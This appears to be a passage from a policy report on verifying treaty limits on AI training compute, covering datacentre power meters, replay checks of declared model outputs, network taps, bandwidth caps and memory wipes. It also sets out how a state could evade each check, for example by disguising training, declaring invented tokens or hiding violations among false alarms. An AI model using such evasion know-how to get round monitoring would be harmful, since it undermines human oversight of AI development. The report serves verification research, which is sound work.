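A meter on the building's power supply would be much less intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in such a reading. During training, the chips alternate about once per second between calculating together at high power and exchanging results at lower power. Inference has no such rhythm, because requests start and finish at different times. The rhythm of a real training run drifts, so the team used a sonar technique that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

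In simulated five-minute windows, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needed to take only two readings per second. Of eight ways to hide a run, only varying the amount of work in each training step enormously defeated the method. This hid up to 73% of the five-minute windows, but inspectors watching for a whole day still caught at least 87% of runs.

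In small training experiments, an operator using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. MIRI had earlier suggested that a state could imitate inference by making training only about 20% slower. The extra computing matters more for larger runs. A run at the draft's limit would grow from 690,000 chip-hours to between 1.3 and 2.5 million, which the toy fleet could supply in its idle time. A run like Grok 4's, which needs 161,000 H100s for 90 days, would need between 311,000 and 591,000 for the same period.

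These power readings all came from a simulated data centre. The training run to be detected uses 90% of the power available for AI work. The version with an honest operator also contains four smaller training runs that together use 5%. If the building held 100,000 chips, each of those smaller runs would use about 1,250, almost four times the 320 needed to reach the draft's limit in 90 days. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether power readings could reveal a 320-chip run, and meters on individual racks would probably suit that task better. Other machinery with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm.

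Meters need protection wherever they are. Baker and colleagues would put them in tamper-evident packaging, watch them with cameras and look for hidden cables or unmetered backup generators. They also warn that a state might compress a declared job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its usual power pattern, and use the saved chip-hours for something else. They call for research into whether this is possible.

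### Runs that nobody declares

All three methods start from known data centres. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider what a regulator could do about companies that understate a training run or do not report it. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

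For declared training runs, the study suggests comparing two estimates of the computing used, one based on chips and hours and the other on the model's size and training data. Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, and only a difference of more than a factor of ten would be implausible enough to count as evidence of a violation. Regulators could derive a third estimate from the electricity used. But the company supplies the information behind all three, so it could make them agree by lying carefully, as could have happened with DeepSeek's tokens and chips.

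To find undeclared runs, regulators could require cloud companies to identify customers who rent large amounts of computing. They could also map large clusters using public announcements, chip sales and satellite images. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to help. A developer could split a run between several cloud companies, and each would have to recognise training on its own chips. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could help them do so.

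A released model's performance is another clue. Performance tends to rise with computing, so if a model performs far better than expected for its declared computing, the declaration is worth questioning. Better algorithms can also explain the gap, though.

### Responding to an ambiguous result

Inspectors who find 8 million unexplained chip-hours in the toy fleet will rarely know whether they have found a secret run or an error in their own estimate. The escalating responses that Baker and colleagues suggest would then apply:

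| Response | What it could involve |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Ask the state about the hours, preferably through a permanent commission of experts |
| Focused investigation | Check more chips, re-run more declared work and interview more staff at the sites in question |
| More intrusive checks | Ask for more than a pass-or-fail result, let more people examine the declarations and eventually read the code |
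| Precautionary pause | Have the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters while the investigation continues |
| Partial penalty or threat | Apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability, to deter a series of small ambiguous violations |

RAND presents the partial penalty as an option that governments could use alongside the others. Without it, a state could keep every monthly gap just small enough to explain away.

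A focused investigation takes both sides time and money, so an honest state has a reason to keep careful records. The normal tests would reveal only whether the state had complied, but more intrusive checks can expose trade secrets. An inspector who reads the code may learn how the state's best models work. An innocent state might refuse such checks for that reason, and inspectors could not easily tell its refusal from a guilty state's.

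Because the process takes time, it suits large runs better than small ones. About 11,000 chips running nonstop for 30 days use 8 million chip-hours. Those chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before the state had answered the first request for clarification. A run like Grok 4's would take them more than three years, which leaves time for every step of the process.

A pause would stop a training run still in progress, but it would not remove a model that the state had already trained and copied. At $2 per chip-hour, switching off the toy fleet would also cost $4.8 million a day in computing, not counting the harm to businesses and people who depend on the services. Governments would probably use a pause only after several other signs pointed to a violation, such as a whistleblower's report from the same site.

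## Testing whether the reported tokens are real

Power meters and current sensors measure what the chips did, but comparing that with reported use also depends on the state's own list of tokens. A state could close almost any gap between the two by adding invented traffic to the list. Inspectors can guard against this with replay, in which they recompute a random sample of the declared outputs to check that the declared model produced them.

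### Which false reports free chips

A false report helps a state hide training only if it leads inspectors to overestimate the chip time the state used to serve tokens. The toy fleet used 50 million chip-hours to serve 180 trillion real output tokens in a month. The table shows how four kinds of report would change the fleet's balance.

| What the state does | Chip-hours credited | Chip-hours really used | Chip-hours freed |
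|---|---|---|---|
| Declares 79 trillion tokens that no model produced | 22 million | none | 22 million |
| Serves all its real traffic at 4-bit precision and declares 8-bit | 50 million | as few as 25 million | up to 25 million |
| Declares 360 trillion cached input tokens as newly processed | 10 million | almost none | about 10 million |
| Has its model write 79 trillion pointless tokens | 22 million | 22 million | none |

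The 4-bit case assumes that memory speed limits the chips, so halving the size of the weights doubles the output. Declaring a large model and answering with a small one would work the same way and could free even more chip capacity.

Pointless tokens don't undermine the check, because chips generating nonsense are busy and can't train a model at the same time. But a state could generate nonsense in huge batches and declare it as quick chat replies. If the batches run five times as fast as inspectors assume, four-fifths of the credited chip time is free for training.

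### Recomputing a reply

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a replay method for customers who want to know whether a company is running the model they pay for. Asking the model the same question again doesn't work, because the same model can give different replies. They cite an experiment in which the same software, always choosing the highest-scoring token, answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different replies.

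The differences come from rounding. A chip rounds each result, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other users' requests are in the batch. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can affect which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then differs.

DiFR avoids most of this problem by having inspectors feed the prompt and the declared reply into the declared model together as input, instead of generating the reply again. This gives them the model's scores for every position at once, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Processing input is also three to five times faster than generating text, so the check takes less compute than the original work.

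The operator and the inspectors also share a random seed. To choose each token, the software adds random noise to the model's scores and picks the highest total. The seed is a number that determines the noise. If both sides use the same one, the noise is identical, and an honest operator's choices can differ from the inspectors' only because of rounding. For each token, the inspectors calculate:

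**Margin = (score + noise of the inspectors' choice) − (score + noise of the declared token)**

The margin is zero when the two tokens match. Rounding occasionally produces a small margin, while a different model produces larger margins, and more often. Inspectors average the margins over many tokens and compare the result with a threshold they set using honest runs on trusted hardware.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million output tokens for each setup. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when the operator was honest. With false alarms held to 1%, 300 tokens were enough for almost perfect detection of a model secretly running at 4-bit precision. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing each user's cache at lower precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

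When the honest runs of the 30-billion-weight model, a mixture of experts, came from different types of GPU, the method missed a slight increase in randomness and a bug that picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. Neither would save a state chip time, so missing them matters little for a balance. But the largest commercial models are also mixtures of experts and are many times bigger, so the results may not carry over to them. When the inspectors' hardware and software matched the operator's, the method detected every deviation within a few thousand tokens.

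The team also tried compressing the model's internal calculations into short fingerprints, which revealed 4-bit precision after only two tokens. But the fingerprints cannot show that the model wrote the text. A state could produce text with little computation, have the declared model read it to get valid fingerprints, and claim to have spent the much longer time the model would have needed to write it. The shared seed largely prevents this, because the text has to consist of the tokens the model would have chosen.

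Inspectors cannot detect cached input by replaying requests, because the model gives the same reply whether the chips processed a conversation again or fetched stored results. They would have to look for declared requests that begin with the same text and count the shared part only once.

### How many checks are enough

Inspectors need to replay only a small sample. If a share *f* of the reports is false and they check *n* at random:

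**Chance of finding at least one false report = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

If 1% of reports are false, 500 checks find at least one with a probability of about 99%. For the same probability with other shares, they need:

| Share of reports that are false | Checks for a 99% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | about 460 |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| 0.01% | about 46,000 |

The 79 trillion invented tokens in the toy fleet would be 30% of its declared output, and 13 checks would probably expose them. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP needs about 690,000 chip-hours, which the state could cover with 2.5 trillion invented tokens, or 1.4% of its declared output. Inspectors would then need about 340 checks. **Replay can therefore detect a lie far smaller than the error in the balance.**

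The number of checks needed depends on the share of reports that are false, whatever the size of the fleet. But a treaty limit is a fixed amount of computing, so a country with a larger fleet can hide that much by falsifying a smaller share of its reports, which takes more checks to catch. A fleet with ten times as many chips and tokens would need about 3,300 checks. If each check covered 5,000 tokens and a chip read 10,000 tokens per second, one chip could do them all in under half an hour.

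Inspectors must sample requests in proportion to their chip time. Otherwise, a state could put all its invented tokens into a few enormous requests, which inspectors would probably miss if every request were equally likely to be chosen.

False alarms also limit the method. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 500 checks of an honest state would flag about five replies. If 1% of reports were false, inspectors would see about ten flags and might struggle to tell the two cases apart. Invented text should fail by a much wider margin than a rounding difference, so inspectors looking for it could flag only larger mismatches. They could also recheck flagged replies on matching hardware.

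### Recording traffic before anyone chooses the sample

Sampling works only if the state can't rewrite its records once it learns which ones inspectors have picked. Naci Cankaya, a researcher on AI verification, addresses this problem in a working paper published by MIRI. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes recording all the traffic and checking a small part of it later:

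1. Inspectors group the chips into units of perhaps a few hundred and put a device called a network tap on every link that connects a unit to the outside.
2. The tap turns the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the data, but doesn't reveal the data itself. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the state keeps the traffic.
3. Inspectors pick some hashes at random. The state has to bring the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
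4. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes and replay the work. The state, the inspectors and a third party each supply a set, and all the sets have to agree before a result leaves the room.

A state cannot claim tokens that never crossed a tapped link, so to report extra tokens it would have to send dummy text, which replay should catch. Replay alone would accept a real reply declared twice, but the state cannot do this because both sides record when each hash arrives.

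*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how the recording device can work without either side having to trust the other's electronics. A piece of fused glass splits the light in the cable that carries the hashes, so the state can confirm that nothing else leaves. The device also overwrites spare fields in the traffic, where a state could hide messages, with random numbers that both sides help to generate. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

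The state would have to store about 36 petabytes of data a month for the toy fleet's 180 trillion tokens. This assumes about 200 bytes of packaging for each output token, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate for a service that sends its reply one token at a time. A month's data would fill 1,800 disks of 20 terabytes each, a modest purchase for an operator with 100,000 chips.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is working on a pilot of such a system, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips.

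### What a ban on large runs needs to know

Cankaya argues that inspectors need evidence about individual pieces of work. He expects coarse measures, such as the share of computing that went to training, to be insufficient against covert development or use. He has in mind a broad agreement that might require models to reason in readable text, allow only approved models and forbid uses such as fraud. If inspectors learned that a country spent 20% of its computing on training, they would still know almost nothing about whether it followed those rules.

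The objection is much weaker against an agreement that bans only large training runs. Such an agreement limits the amount of computing, so inspectors don't need to know what a reply said, and they need to know which model produced it only because that affects the chip time. The training share is relevant evidence, but it must be as precise as the balance. In a million-chip fleet, an error of one percentage point could hide a run 30 times the draft treaty's limit, though not one of 10^26 FLOP.

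Replay still helps with such a ban because it makes the declared traffic more trustworthy. But inspectors could leave out the most intrusive part of Cankaya's design, the AI programs that would read sampled replies to look for forbidden uses.

### Privacy and cost

Even without those programs, the sealed room has to handle customers' messages and the weights of the state's best models. The inspectors' computers would process this data, so the state would have to make sure those computers can't send any of it out. Cankaya notes that even a few leaked bits could matter. A device could leak one bit through a deliberate failure, so he wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many failures they will tolerate. The room might need only three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard than a whole data centre.

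Cryptography might eventually replace the room. A zero-knowledge proof lets the state prove the result of a calculation without revealing the data. Such proofs are slow to produce, and Cankaya cites a system that needs 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-weight model. But the state would need to prove only a sample of requests. He calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a fleet of 200,000. If all the proofs succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests were false.

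In that fleet, 0.028% of the chip time is equivalent to 56 chips running full time. Over 90 days, they could complete a training run of about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the draft's limit. Cankaya estimates that the proofs would cost about ten times as much for a model 100 times larger. Reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still unsolved.

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The replay takes so little computing that most of the cost would come from the taps, the sealed rooms and the people guarding them.

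### Telling a fault from cheating

A replay can fail because the record was fabricated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the inspectors' software has a mistake, and inspectors can't tell which from the failure alone. Cankaya warns that the checks won't deter anyone if states can explain away every failure as a malfunction, and that the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every malfunction as a violation. He proposes tests to find the usual causes of false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest, but he leaves the design of that procedure to later work.

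A commenter on the forum copy of his paper called this the least specified part of the design. A cheating state could keep its violations as rare as ordinary false alarms and wait until inspectors got used to ignoring alarms. The commenter worried mainly about AI programs that judge a reply's purpose, because they would make many mistakes. Replay used to enforce a ban on large runs is less exposed to this problem. Because inspectors feed in the recorded text, a single memory error should produce one wrong token in a reply that otherwise matches, while an invented reply should mismatch throughout.

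Exact replay would remove more of the ambiguity. Cankaya thinks operators can make it possible by recording the chip type, the model weights, the software versions, how they divided the work between chips and the size of each batch. The same commenter had objected earlier that exact replay would force operators to freeze their whole software stack, which would slow down honest work and give them a reason to keep important projects off monitored chips. Cankaya answered that much common model-serving software already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the previous ones and can't be spot-checked with little compute.

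Cankaya suggests starting with inference and examining finished models until inspectors can verify training. That order suits compute accounting because most of the declared tokens come from serving users. But an agreement that permits small training runs would still need a way to check them.

### Making spare chips bad at training

Inspectors could make spare chip-hours less useful instead of accounting for every one. Plan A in *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes this approach. It recommends an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Inspectors would still use taps and replay, but operators would also have to limit the links between racks and regularly wipe the racks' memory.

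Racks of AI chips usually have two networks. The backend network carries the large exchanges of weight updates that training needs, and the frontend network carries prompts and replies. Plan A would remove the backend network. An outside assessment from July 2026 found that this alone might not slow training much, because the frontend network could carry about 1 terabyte per second per rack, compared with about 4 for the backend. Both speeds are a chatbot's estimates and have wide margins of error.

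The assessment therefore adds a limit of 10 megabytes per second on each rack's frontend link, since a rack serving text probably needs only a few. At that speed, a full set of updates for a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take 28 hours to leave the rack.

Some training methods exchange much less data. Training for Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, compressed the updates 146-fold and sent them once every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-weight model, each rack would calculate for five minutes and then transmit for almost 50 minutes, making training about ten times slower. The assessment's target is a slowdown of 1,000 times, because even in an optimistic case about 0.1% of the world's AI computing might escape monitoring, and a cheater facing a greater slowdown would use those unmonitored chips instead.

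With a slowdown on that scale, the balance could tolerate much more unexplained capacity. A million-chip fleet with 20% of its capacity unexplained could hide a run of 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. If training were ten times slower, the hidden run could reach 6 × 10^25 FLOP, still far above the draft's limit. If it were 1,000 times slower, the run could reach only 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the limit.

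It isn't clear how well low-communication training works at large scale. Covenant-72B used only 20 groups of chips, while a large data centre has thousands. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralized run so far at about 0.1% of frontier scale. If the frontier means Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the draft treaty's limit. The small size of these runs is reassuring if the aim is to ban frontier runs, but much less so if the aim is to enforce the draft treaty.

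Limits on outside links don't slow a run that fits inside one rack, as with the 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart proposed. A rack of 72 newer chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over five months, but wiping the rack's memory would interrupt the run. To do this, the operator fills the memory with random data, and inspectors ask for parts of it back. If the rack returns the right data quickly enough, its memory had no room for anything else, and the operator can then reload an approved model.

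The frequency of the wipes determines how much they slow a hidden training run. Suppose the run involves a model with 50 billion weights and must save ten bytes per weight, or 500 gigabytes in all. At 10 megabytes per second, saving this outside the rack would take 14 hours, and loading it again another 14. Daily wipes would therefore stop the run, while weekly wipes would take up only about a sixth of its time.

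Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of chips takes tens of minutes, while wiping built-in solid-state drives takes hours. In Amodo's initial test, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Daily wipes would be impractical at that speed, so operators would probably have to keep the drives outside the racks.

Bandwidth limits have firmer support. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments with real AI chips in which such limits separated training from inference. Inspectors would look only at information about the traffic, such as its volume, not at its content, so the method protects privacy better than replay. It is less suitable for services that send or receive video, because they could need far more than 10 megabytes per second.

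Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Those figures are for hardware that mostly still has to be developed. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Dave Friedman notes that, according to Plan A's own verification assessment, many essential systems do not yet exist, and work on physical inspection, side-channel protection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Amodo, too, rated only four of the 17 engineering tasks as active.

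Friedman doubts that governments could get from such prototypes to monitoring about 99% of the world's AI computing in roughly three years. He also argues that the system would still require trust, because each side would have to believe the other's initial count of its chips and trust the inspectors not to spy. His criticism seems right for a worldwide system, but replaying samples at a few large declared sites would require much less. He also favours managed access to declared civilian clusters as an early step.

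### What replay cannot show

Replay shows that a declared model produced a declared reply, but not what the reply was for, so answers generated to train another model would also pass. Reading the samples would not reveal their purpose either, because a solved maths problem looks the same whether it went to a student or into a training file.

Replay also can't show what chips were doing if the state declared no work for them. If inspectors replayed all 180 trillion of the toy fleet's tokens and found no errors, 22 million chip-hours would still be unexplained, enough for about 32 runs at the draft treaty's limit. If inspectors accept that those chips were idle, the state doesn't need to invent tokens to hide such runs.

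The taps offer some protection here because they make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building. Cankaya thinks guards and shielding could keep hidden channels, such as radio signals, below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. He relies on other methods for undeclared data centres, such as tracking chips from the factory.

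Keeping the model inside the building works only while the agreement lasts. A state that had trained a forbidden model on its own chips, in its own building, could use the model as soon as it expelled the inspectors.
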